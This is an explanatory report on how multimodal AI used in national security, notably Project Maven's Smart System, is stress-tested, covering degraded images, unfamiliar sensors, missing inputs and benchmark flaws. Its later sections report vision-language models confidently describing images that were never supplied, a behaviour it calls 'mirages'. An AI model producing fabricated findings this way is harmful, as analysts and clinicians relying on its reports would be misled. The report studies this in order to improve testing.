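# Stress testing multimodal AI for national security: what it can and cannot establish about reliability

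## What are multimodal AI systems used for in national security, and what is a stress test?

A multimodal AI model takes two or more kinds of input, such as images, text, radar or audio, and produces one output from them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of power grids and other infrastructure use these models to process more sensor data than their staff could look at. Before relying on a model, they can stress-test it by running it on degraded, missing, conflicting or hostile inputs to see where it fails. It is hard to determine how well the results predict the model's behaviour in the field.

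An analyst might ask a multimodal system whether a long vehicle parked beside a tree line is a missile launcher. She gives it a satellite image, a radar return from the same spot (the pattern of radio waves reflected from the object), and a text report from the day before about a launcher moving along a nearby road. The system answers "launcher" with 90% confidence. But the image may be hazy, the radar may be of a type the model wasn't trained on, the report may be about another vehicle, or an opponent may have built a decoy. Any of these could make the answer wrong, and the analyst can't tell from the 90% figure whether one of them has.

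### How several inputs become one answer

Two kinds of system could answer her question. The first, sensor fusion, combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, for example of what an object is and where it is. Engineers usually build a sensor fusion model for a single task. They first align the data so that the radar return and the image refer to the same patch of ground at about the same time. Then they choose at what stage to combine the data. They can merge the raw measurements. They can also pass each input through its own neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers describing its main features, and merge the lists. Or they can use a separate model to make an estimate from each input and then combine the estimates.

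Combining verdicts is the easiest method to illustrate with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose the area has one launcher for every 50 other long vehicles, so the odds start at 1 to 50. An image like this one turns up 20 times as often with launchers as with other vehicles, and a radar return like this one 10 times as often. Multiplying gives 1/50 × 20 × 10 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher, a probability of 80%. The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently, and a good decoy is designed to fool both. If everything that looks like a launcher to the camera also looks like one to the radar, the radar adds nothing, the odds stay at 20 to 50, and the probability is 29%.

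A vision-language model is a multimodal model that takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, the software cuts the image into small squares, and an image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. Another layer converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image pieces and the analyst's question as one long sequence and produces its answer one word fragment at a time. The model learns to associate the word "launcher" with a shape from a very large collection of images and text, not from a rule written by an engineer. Unless the developers have trained an encoder for radar, someone has to render the radar return as a picture or describe it in words before the model can use it.

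A fusion model typically gives a class, a position and a score, and testers can check each against the truth. A vision-language model can reply that a vehicle is probably a launcher, although its cab looks more like a crane carrier's. An analyst may find that reply more useful, but it is harder to mark right or wrong, and rewording the question may change it.

In defence, commanders use multimodal AI for targeting. The software finds possible targets in drone or satellite video and presents them alongside other data about the area. In intelligence, analysts use language models to look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections and to ask questions about collections of documents in ordinary English. In critical infrastructure, electricity companies inspect power lines with drones that carry both an ordinary and a thermal camera. Software that combines the two kinds of image can help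 distinguish a failing connector from sun-warmed metal.

### Project Maven

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, combines the targeting and intelligence uses. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 in the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, with algorithms that detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, spoke that summer of 38 classes of object and said he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms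 to War Zone by Year's End*. Maven was not really multimodal at this stage, because it took in imagery and produced labels.

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner. Most people now use "Maven" to mean the Maven Smart System (MSS), a software platform. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* dates the platform's beginnings to late 2020, when the army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in the first of a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It distinguishes the Maven programme, which also includes work on automated target recognition, from MSS, the platform that draws on those recognition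 models and many other feeds.

In 2024 the version of MSS at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. MSS can combine sources such as drone video, ground-based radar, intercepted signals, documents and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the video with a yellow box. The user checks the label, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen. Large language models, trained on broad collections of text, came later. They let users ask questions in plain language and look for patterns across many detections.

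MSS is a platform that holds many models, some of which take only one kind of input. Much of the combining happens on the map or in the mind of the person looking at it. A test of one model covers only part of this process, and that part can change. Anthropic's Claude supplied the language functions until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. CSIS could not establish which model, if any, would replace it. Test results for Claude would not carry over to a new model.

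The public evidence on how well MSS works is mostly about speed and manpower. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell, which had more than 2,000. The comparison does not show whether so small a cell would do as well outside an exercise, or how many targets either cell got wrong. The accuracy of Maven's detectors is a separate question, which a later section covers.

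Use of MSS has grown quickly. A five-year contract of May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command had it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, a rise he linked to the campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October a new licence opened the system to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Before that, only certain Marine units had access,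 and only over a network for secret material.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that MSS become a program of record, meaning an approved acquisition programme with a settled place in the budget, by the end of September. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and gave future contracting to the Army, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. Maven's geospatial work already had program-of-record status, as *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) noted, which is why some accounts give an earlier date. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the MSS change as an order to be carried out, and Terrill did not mention it in October.

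### Reliability and the conditions attached to it

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Testers must specify each part of that definition before they can measure reliability. For the launcher detector, "failure" could mean labeling a crane carrier as a launcher (a false alarm) or failing to detect a real launcher (a miss). A model can produce few false alarms but many misses, or the reverse. Its developers can usually reduce one type of error, while increasing the other, by changing the score at which the model raises an alert.

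The "stated conditions" come from the operational profile, which is the mix of conditions a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. Suppose the detector errs on 2% of images of clear desert, 5% of hazy ones and 30% of images of snowy forest. In a theatre where those make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the work, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7%. In a theatre with 10% clear desert, 30% haze and 60% snowy forest, the same detector's error rate is 19.7%. A reliability figure is therefore close to meaningless without a profile, and the profile for a war that has not started is partly guesswork.

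Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can result from a move from desert to forest, a new camouflage pattern or a replacement camera. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the Department of the Air Force by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, treats such shifts as certain to occur. Its example is a model that mislabels an object because its training data included nothing of that kind, and the label is then used in a targeting decision.

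A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with known answers and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. If the launcher detector scores 95% on a benchmark of 10,000 satellite images, it got 9,500 of them right. How well that score predicts its accuracy on next month's images depends on how closely those images resemble the benchmark. The model's stated confidence needs a separate check for calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the vehicles it calls launchers with 90% confidence will be launchers.

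A stress test changes the inputs or conditions to find where performance breaks down. Testers might take images that the detector handles well and add haze in steps until it starts to miss launchers.

### Searching for failures and counting them

People use the word "test" for two activities with different purposes. One is a search for failures. The testers pick the inputs they think most likely to break the model, and if one idea works they try more like it. Suppose they try 500 images chosen this way and the detector fails on 40. Those failures reveal a good deal about what goes wrong and give the developers something to fix, but the testers can't conclude that the detector fails 8% of the time, because they chose the images for being difficult.

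To estimate how often failures occur, testers instead draw cases at random from the operational profile, or weight them to match it, without favoring interesting ones. This produces a failure rate with a margin of error, but it can easily miss rare failures. If launchers under snow appear in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the detector could fail on every such image without affecting the score.

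A programme needs both. Most stress tests belong to the search, and trouble starts when someone reads their results as a rate, or takes a good rate as proof that a search would find nothing. These are the main kinds:

| Kind of stress test | What the testers do | Example with the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | Lower the quality of an input | Add haze or blur to the satellite image |
| Missing input | Remove an input; in modality ablation, the aim is to see how much the model depended on it | Withhold the radar return |
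| Conflicting input | Supply inputs that disagree | Pair an image of a crane carrier with a report of a launcher |
| New place or sensor | Use data unlike the training data | Try snowy forest after training on desert |
| Hostile input | Change the scene or the data in order to cause an error | Put out a decoy, or paint a misleading pattern on a real launcher |
| Simulation | Generate scenes by computer and vary them | Render the vehicle at every angle of the sun |
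| Field trial | Run the system with real equipment in real surroundings | Park launchers and lookalikes on a range and have analysts search for them |

Simulation and field trials are settings in which testers can apply any of the other changes. Testers can simulate thousands of combinations, but the quality of the results depends on how accurately the simulation imitates the sensor. A field trial uses real haze and real radar, but weather and budget limit it to a few combinations.

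The armed forces also divide testing by its place in a project. Developmental testing finds and fixes faults while a system is being built. Operational testing uses representative users, equipment and conditions to judge whether the system works for its mission. The US Air Force has traditionally finished developmental testing of an aircraft before starting operational testing. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI, because developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change, and each retrained model has to be tested again.

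### Why a target list needs different evidence

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. If an AI office assistant puts the wrong date in a meeting summary, someone who was there can usually correct it in a few minutes. A wrong entry on a target list can lead to a strike that kills people who had nothing to do with the fighting. Nobody can reverse that, and the strike may destroy the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. With an error rate of 1%, a list of 1,000 targets contains about ten wrong ones.

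For the office assistant, a decent benchmark score and a few weeks of trial use are probably enough, because users will find the remaining faults before they do much harm. For the target list, testers need to estimate the failure rate in the theatre where it will be used, counting false alarms and misses separately, with a margin of error narrow enough to be useful. They also need to search hard for conditions that the estimate could have missed. Palantir has responded to such worries by saying that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, Newsmax reported. That is a safeguard to the extent that those people catch the errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, is a reason to measure how many they catch.

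Whether a system is safety-critical depends on its use, so one part of a platform can be safety-critical while another is not. According to Terrill, the Marines now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon's AI chief has spoken of using MSS for logistics and budgeting data. A year of trouble-free budget queries would be fair evidence that the system is reliable for that task, but it would be very little evidence that it is reliable at identifying a vehicle by a tree line.

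## What happens to accuracy when images are degraded or unfamiliar?

In a full corruption sweep, testers alter a benchmark's images in many ways and at several strengths, and record the accuracy each time. The questions stay the same, so a drop in accuracy comes from the change to the images. A small sweep might add haze to a satellite image in steps until a detector starts to miss launchers.

### How a corruption sweep works

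Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 vision-language models with 49 kinds of image change, including blur, grain, fog, snow, compression, rotation, watermarks and blocks that cover part of the picture. They applied 42 of the changes at mild, medium and strong levels. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which brings the total to 133 settings. They also asked every question once with the original image and once with no image.

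The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and fairly small, with 4 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main results come from the nine models that answer directly. The other two write out a chain of reasoning first. The questions came from two existing benchmarks. In MMBench, the answer usually depends on what is in the picture, while MMMU-Pro has harder questions on academic and professional subjects. The team used only a fifth of each benchmark, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, but each model still had to give about 190,000 answers.

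They scored the results with three formulas:

- accuracy drop = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on changed images
- visual gain = accuracy on clean images − accuracy with no image
- relative corruption error = accuracy drop ÷ visual gain × 100%

Relative corruption error divides the lost accuracy by visual gain because a model can get many questions right without the picture, by guessing or from general knowledge. (The next section covers tests that remove the image.) Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scores 90.2% on clean MMBench images and has a visual gain of 48.2 points, so it scores 42.0% with no image at all. The most harmful change lowers its accuracy by 30.2 points to 60.0%, which is only 18 points above its score with no image. The relative corruption error is 30.2 ÷ 48.2, so this one change removes about 63% of the accuracy that the image added.

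On MMMU-Pro, the same model's worst drop is only 9.0 points, but its visual gain is 11.4 points, so the relative error is 79%. By this measure, the smaller drop is more serious. But the ratio is unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gains 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, or about 38 questions, and its average relative error is minus 6.8%, which means its accuracy was slightly higher on average with damaged images. The difference is half a point, or two or three questions out of 532, which could easily be chance.

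### Which changes did the most harm

Mild glass blur, which shifts nearby pixels about as frosted glass does, cost the nine models an average of 8.1 percentage points on MMBench. Strong darkening, which looks much worse to a person, cost 1.6. The most harmful setting for every model was strong upsampling, in which software calculates new pixels from the ones around them, as it does when it enlarges a picture. The loss ranged from 26.3 points to 33.9. The averages for the three Qwen3-VL models that answer directly show how differently the changes behave as they get stronger:

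| Change to the image | Points lost, mild | Points lost, medium | Points lost, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion (uneven stretching) | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in poor light) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the image encoder processes a picture, square by square. Darkening or compressing the picture leaves edges and shapes in roughly the same place within each square. Glass blur, stretching and resampling move or smear them, so the encoder produces numbers unlike those it produced in training. This explanation fits the pattern but is still a hypothesis.

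Turning images upside down lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1. I would discount both results somewhat because part of the loss may come from the scoring. If a question asks what is at the top of a picture or what colour a car is, the alteration changes the correct answer, but the benchmark still uses the old one.

Average scores can hide large drops under particular settings. Qwen3-VL-30B has the lowest average relative error on MMBench, 3.5%, but loses 29.4 points under one setting. Larger models are not reliably more robust, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen has a smaller worst drop than the 30-billion-parameter one. Longer reasoning doesn't help much on degraded images either. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scores 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly, but both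 score between 26% and 27% under strong upsampling.

### Why passing the harshest test does not clear the milder ones

Mild glass blur reduced accuracy more than strong glass blur in all four model families. For Gemma-3-12B, one of the nine models, the mild setting lowered accuracy by 10.7 points and the strong setting by 5.5. Running only the strong setting of each change would save money, but testers could not then assume that a model that copes with it would also cope with milder settings.

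The plan also fails when testers judge by eye which conditions are harshest. A team that tested heavy compression and near-darkness would see small losses in accuracy and might conclude that the model is robust. If someone then added a step that resizes the incoming video, accuracy would fall by 30 points on pictures that look fine to the analyst.

Saxena and colleagues call visual severity a weak predictor of difficulty, which seems to me a little too strong. Across the nine models on MMBench, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 2 of 378 cases at the mild setting, 9 at medium and 38 at strong. Stronger changes are usually worse, and a tester looking for failures should try them. But a claim that a model is safe under mild conditions has to hold for each condition, and glass blur caused both of the large drops at the mild setting, which nobody would have predicted by looking at the images.

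They also treat every departure from the expected order as real, because they fixed the random seeds and a rerun would give the same numbers. But a different sample of 869 questions would give different numbers, so differences of a point or so mean little, though the glass blur result is much larger.

Testers have to run each change at several strengths, and they should begin with the changes their own software makes. Engineers can't predict the weather in future images, but they can find out exactly how their system crops, resizes and compresses an image before the model receives it, and they can test those steps.

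### Satellite images under cloud, noise and cover

MMBench and MMMU-Pro are general question sets, not collections of overhead imagery. Min, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RemoteShield*, ran a smaller test on pictures taken from above. They added simulated cloud and fog, with lower contrast and some blur, and controlled all of it with a single strength setting between 0 and 1, which they fixed at 0.45. They also had a language model reword the questions as a hurried, chatty or vague user might put them. A model passed the object-finding task if the box it drew overlapped the correct one by more than half, measured as the shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

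| Model | Naming the type of scene, clean → disturbed | Answering questions, clean → disturbed | Finding an object, clean → disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 68.2 → 63.3 | 71.4 → 58.3 | 54.0 → 49.4 |
| GeoChat (built for overhead images) | 65.4 → 39.3 | 81.0 → 49.0 | 25.2 → 7.4 |
| RemoteReasoner (built for overhead images) | 65.4 → 54.6 | 68.7 → 53.4 | 36.9 → 27.8 |
| RemoteShield (retrained Qwen3-VL-8B) | 75.1 → 70.7 | 89.5 → 86.7 | 68.5 → 64.4 |

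GeoChat beats Qwen by almost 10 points on clean questions but trails it by more than 9 when cloud is added to the images and the questions are reworded. An agency that chose between them on the clean score would have picked the worse model for a cloudy theatre. EarthDial, another specialist model, was less brittle, falling from 92.8% to 80.0% on the same questions and staying well ahead of both. Because the images and the wording changed together, these figures don't isolate the effect of cloud.

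Further training on clean images can make a model less accurate on disturbed ones. When Min and colleagues trained Qwen further on clean satellite examples only, its object-finding score rose from 54.0% to 56.4% on clean inputs but fell from 49.4% to 46.3% on disturbed ones. Testing on clean inputs alone would have shown only the improvement.

To remedy this, Min and colleagues sample several answers to clean and disturbed versions of the same question, then train the model to prefer the best answer to the worst in either condition. This clearly improves the scores (bottom row of the table), but it is less clear that the model copes better with cloud. In a separate test, they raised the strength of the image disturbance from 0.10 to 0.85. The original model's object-finding score fell from 53.9% to 35.7%, and the retrained model's fell from 68.9% to 50.6%. They describe the retrained model's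 decline as more gradual, which is true as a percentage of its starting score, but both models lost about 18 points. Its retraining also used synthetic cloud from the same generator that produced the test images, so its scores may overstate how well it handles real cloud. The section on field performance discusses whether synthetic changes predict real ones.

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on military subjects. The team, which includes researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, collected 10,738 optical images of launch sites, training grounds, radar facilities, ports, barracks and airports in 24 countries. One group of questions uses images with added grain or random black and white pixels, and another uses images with random patches covered. The models averaged 54% with noise and 56% with patches covered. GPT-4o, from 2024,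 scored 80% and 82%, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 54% and 61%.

Lai and colleagues interpret the noise scores as a clear drop for most models. However, they do not report scores for the same questions on clean images, so we cannot tell how much of the error the noise caused. In the part of the benchmark without added noise, GPT-5.4 scored only 41% at naming the type of site, compared with 77% for GPT-4o, so GPT-5.4's low score under noise may have little to do with the noise.

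Some of the numbers in *RRS-10K* also look like clerical errors. Gemini 3 Flash's score with patches covered is 80.15% in the text but 83.15% in the table, and two unrelated models have almost identical rows of results. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scores zero at locating objects, though it scored 54% on the clean images in *RemoteShield*. The two tasks use different pictures, but a score of exactly zero suggests to me that the model writes coordinates in a different format from the one the scoring expects. I would use this benchmark for little more than rough comparisons.

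### Can a model tell that an image is bad?

A degraded image does less harm if the model warns the analyst about it. Real images also tend to have several faults at once, such as haze, blur and compression, and a test sweep can't cover all the combinations. Testing only pairs of the 42 graded changes in *VLM-RobustBench*, at three strengths each, would take 7,749 settings.

*SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise such faults in overhead images. The team sampled places on six continents. They applied faults of known type and strength to clean images, and used real images for faults that are hard to imitate, such as cloud cover and radar speckle. The benchmark has 10,815 items covering 22 kinds of fault. Its multiple-choice questions ask whether an image is degraded, what is wrong with it, and how bad it is. The team tested 29 models and also gave the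 questions to people.

On single images, the human score was 89.8%, compared with 75.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 62.5% for GPT-5.4. When an image had several faults, the human score stayed at 90.0%, but Gemini fell from 79.7% on images with one fault to 41.2%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 64.2% to 41.5%. Neither model did much better than blind guessing, which would score between 25% and 50% because the questions offered two to four options. Two of the open-weight Qwen models did better on images with several faults, scoring about 58%.

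The models also wrote short inspection reports, which another language model scored from 0 to 2 against a reference. GPT-5.4's reports scored higher than the human reports for completeness (1.84 against 1.70), but lower for correctness (1.47 against 1.57) and for avoiding unsupported claims (1.56 against 1.92). The comparison may favour GPT-5.4 because its predecessor, GPT-5.2, drafted the references, although people then checked them. Zhong and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the general pattern, in which reports read well but often name the wrong fault or misjudge how bad it is.

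*SenseBench* provides evidence against the analyst relying on a model's own account of whether an image was good enough. Its results are not accuracy drops of the kind a sweep measures, because a model might fail to name the speckle in an image and still identify the launcher, or describe every fault correctly and miss the launcher.

It is also one of the few sources here with results for leading commercial models of early 2026. *VLM-RobustBench* tests models only up to 30 billion parameters, and *RRS-10K* includes several commercial models but has no clean baseline. So none of these benchmarks shows how many points a frontier model loses on overhead images for each kind and strength of damage, which is the figure a buyer would most want.

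### Changes that no filter imitates

Filters can only alter images that the testers already have. They can add haze to an image of a desert base, but they can't show how a model would perform on a base in a northern forest in January. A new region has different soil, roofs and road layouts, and different civilian vehicles that might be confused with a launcher. In winter, snow hides outlines and the low sun casts long shadows. If the model had learned to recognise the launcher partly by its midday summer shadow, it may do badly in these conditions, and the blur and noise tests would not have revealed the problem.

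A new sensor changes how much detail an image shows. A launcher 12 metres long covers 24 pixels at half a metre per pixel and less than half a pixel at 30 metres per pixel. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists captioning datasets with resolutions from 2 centimetres to 128 metres per pixel. Testers can imitate the loss of detail by shrinking an image, but a different satellite also has its own colour bands, processing and faults, some of which never appear in ordinary photographs. In *SenseBench*, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 70% on questions about general faults such as blur and 56% on faults typical of remote sensing, such as missing scan lines.

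To simulate a different viewing angle, software can skew a flat picture, but it can't add the side of a vehicle that the camera never recorded or hide what a tree would have hidden from that angle. For a new type of launcher, there may be no picture to alter.

To test for such changes with real images, testers can keep every image from one country, one winter or one satellite out of training and use those images for the test. A random split would put pictures of the same base in both the training set and the test set, so the score would be a poor guide to accuracy on bases elsewhere. Suppose a detector scores 92% on a random split and 78% on a country that it was not trained on (both figures are invented). Some of the 14-point gap might arise because that country is harder, with more forest and more lookalikes. To find out, the testers can train a second detector with some images from that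 country included and test both detectors on the country's remaining images. A score of 80% for the second detector would mean that most of the gap came from difficulty, while 91% would mean that nearly all of it came from unfamiliarity and that collecting local images before deployment would fix most of it.

This is harder with a large vision-language model, because testers usually can't inspect its vast training set and may not know which countries or vehicles are new to it. Images taken after the model's release are the safest choice, since they can't have been in the training data.

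*RRS-10K* comes closest to testing unfamiliar subjects, because military sites are rare in most image collections. Gemini 3 Flash named the type of site correctly 88% of the time. Identifying what a facility is for was harder, with Gemini scoring 67%, GPT-4o 64%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 40%. There is no matching set of ordinary sites, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the sites being rare and how much from the questions being hard. Lai and colleagues report results by task but not by country, season or satellite, although their collection covers 24 countries and would allow at least a comparison by country.

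Radar and infrared images are probably the largest shift for these models. Zhou and colleagues surveyed more than 120 datasets that pair overhead images with text. Most entries in their table of captioning datasets contain only ordinary colour images, and a few include radar or infrared. In a radar image, metal edges can look bright while a smooth road looks black, and a model trained mainly on colour photographs has had little chance to learn this. *SenseBench* contains some real radar images, but its headline scores combine them with optical ones, and its questions concern image faults rather than what is on the ground. *RRS-10K* uses only optical images and leaves other sensors to future work.

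None of these benchmarks therefore shows how often a vision-language model correctly identifies a vehicle in a radar or thermal image. This gap matters to the analyst assessing the possible launcher, because she would rely most on radar when cloud hides the vehicle from the camera.

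## Does the model use every input it is given?

A vision-language model can answer many questions about a picture correctly without using the picture, as the image-free scores in the previous section showed. It may guess, draw on general knowledge, or pick up clues in the wording of the question or the answer options. The same question and its answer may also have been in its training data. Benchmark scores count correct answers reached in any of these ways.

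This matters to the analyst with the vehicle by the tree line, because she wants the image as evidence separate from the report about a launcher on a nearby road. If the model answers "launcher" mainly because of the report, and she weighs its answer alongside the report, she is counting the report twice. That does no harm if the report is about this vehicle, but if it is about another one, she may miss evidence in the image that could have shown her the mistake.

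Testers have three main ways to check. In modality ablation, they remove the image, and any accuracy above chance that remains must come from something else. In option shuffling, they change the order of the answers, which should make no difference to a model that recognises the right one. In image substitution, they swap the image for one that makes a different option correct and see whether the model's answer changes too.

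### Medical questions that need a picture

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used all three methods on medical questions. The scores don't indicate how well a model reads satellite images, but the same methods can be used to test that, since they need only pictures, questions and an answer key.

The team first removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*. The small drop on *JAMA* could equally mean that the model is robust to a missing image or that the questions never needed one. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that text alone was enough for most of the *JAMA* questions. The effect of removing images therefore depends on the questions as well as the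 model, and testers have to know which questions need the image before they can conclude anything about the model.

Gu and colleagues then picked 175 NEJM questions that, in the clinicians' judgement, nobody could answer properly without the image. Some ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each has five options, so blind guessing would score 20%. For the substitution test, they took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, which then became the right answer. These are the results, in percent correct:

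| Model | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

With 175 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 points, so the four scores in the thirties are clearly above chance. Much of the excess seems to come from the options. When the team replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. There are two likely reasons. Test writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so a model may be able to guess the right one from the set. Or the question may have been in the model's training data, since many of these questions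 are public online, and the model may recognize it from its options. Replacing the options removes both clues. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

The shuffling result is weaker. Without the image, shuffling the answer options lowered three of the models' scores by between 4 and 6 points and did not lower o4-mini's. Gu and colleagues take the losses as a sign that the models rely on the position of an answer. But GPT-5's loss was ten questions out of 175. With the image present, the same shuffle raised its score by eight questions. They accept that this rise may be chance, and the fall may be too. Repeating the shuffle 20 or 30 times would be an easy way to settle whether it is.

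Gu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy after substitution to learned associations between certain pictures and certain answers. The same figures also show that GPT-5 uses the image a good deal. If it had ignored the images, it would still have chosen the old answer 83.3% of the time after the swap, leaving at most 16.7% for the new one. It chose the new one 51.7% of the time, so the picture must have changed its answer in at least 35% of cases. Some of the errors may be old answers that the model kept, and others may be misreadings of a new image that was harder than the original, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Testers can separate the two by recording which wrong option the model chose.

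The size of the drop in score can also mislead. GPT-4o is the most robust model in the table by this measure, because its score rose by 5 points after the swap, but the newer GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more of the swapped questions right. Gu and colleagues conclude that newer models have improved even under the stricter tests, though modestly.

GPT-4o's score of 3.4% without the image (six of 175 questions) may reflect the safest behaviour in the table, even though it looks like the worst result. The model scored below chance because it often refused to choose a diagnosis without seeing the picture. It still scored 68.9% without images on the *JAMA* questions, where the text usually contained enough information. A score that counts only right answers penalises refusals as heavily as wrong diagnoses and rewards lucky guesses. Testers who remove an input should count right answers, wrong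 answers and refusals separately.

Asking the model to explain itself does not show whether it used the image. Gu and colleagues read through explanations and found correct answers that rested on features the image did not contain. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* evaluated the older GPT-4V on NEJM's image quiz and found faulty reasoning behind 35.5% of its correct answers, most often in its description of the image.

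### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without attaching an image or warning that it was missing. The questions covered 20 subjects, including satellite images, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details with no sign of doubt in over 60% of cases on average. When the prompt included the kind of extra instructions that evaluators often add, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so current rates may differ.

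Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. The details can be as specific as a car's number plate, and they are biased. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, 200 times for each kind. The model reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. The practical danger is that an upload fails without an error message and the analyst gets a confident description of a vehicle that no camera recorded. Software outside the model can easily check that an image file has arrived.

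The team also calculated a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy on a benchmark without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The visual gain in the previous section is the difference between the same two numbers. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 71%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images.

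That figure overstates the problem somewhat because it includes correct guesses. MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's figure from 71% to 57%. The distortion is larger for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% there with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%, although it has learned nothing from the text.

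How testers remove the image also affects the result. Many tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they sent the same questions without mentioning the missing image. They suspect that a model proceeding as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. A simpler explanation is that the model does less work on a question when told to guess. Either way, telling the model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the image. Testers should also run the test without mentioning that the image is missing, which is closer to what happens when an upload fails.

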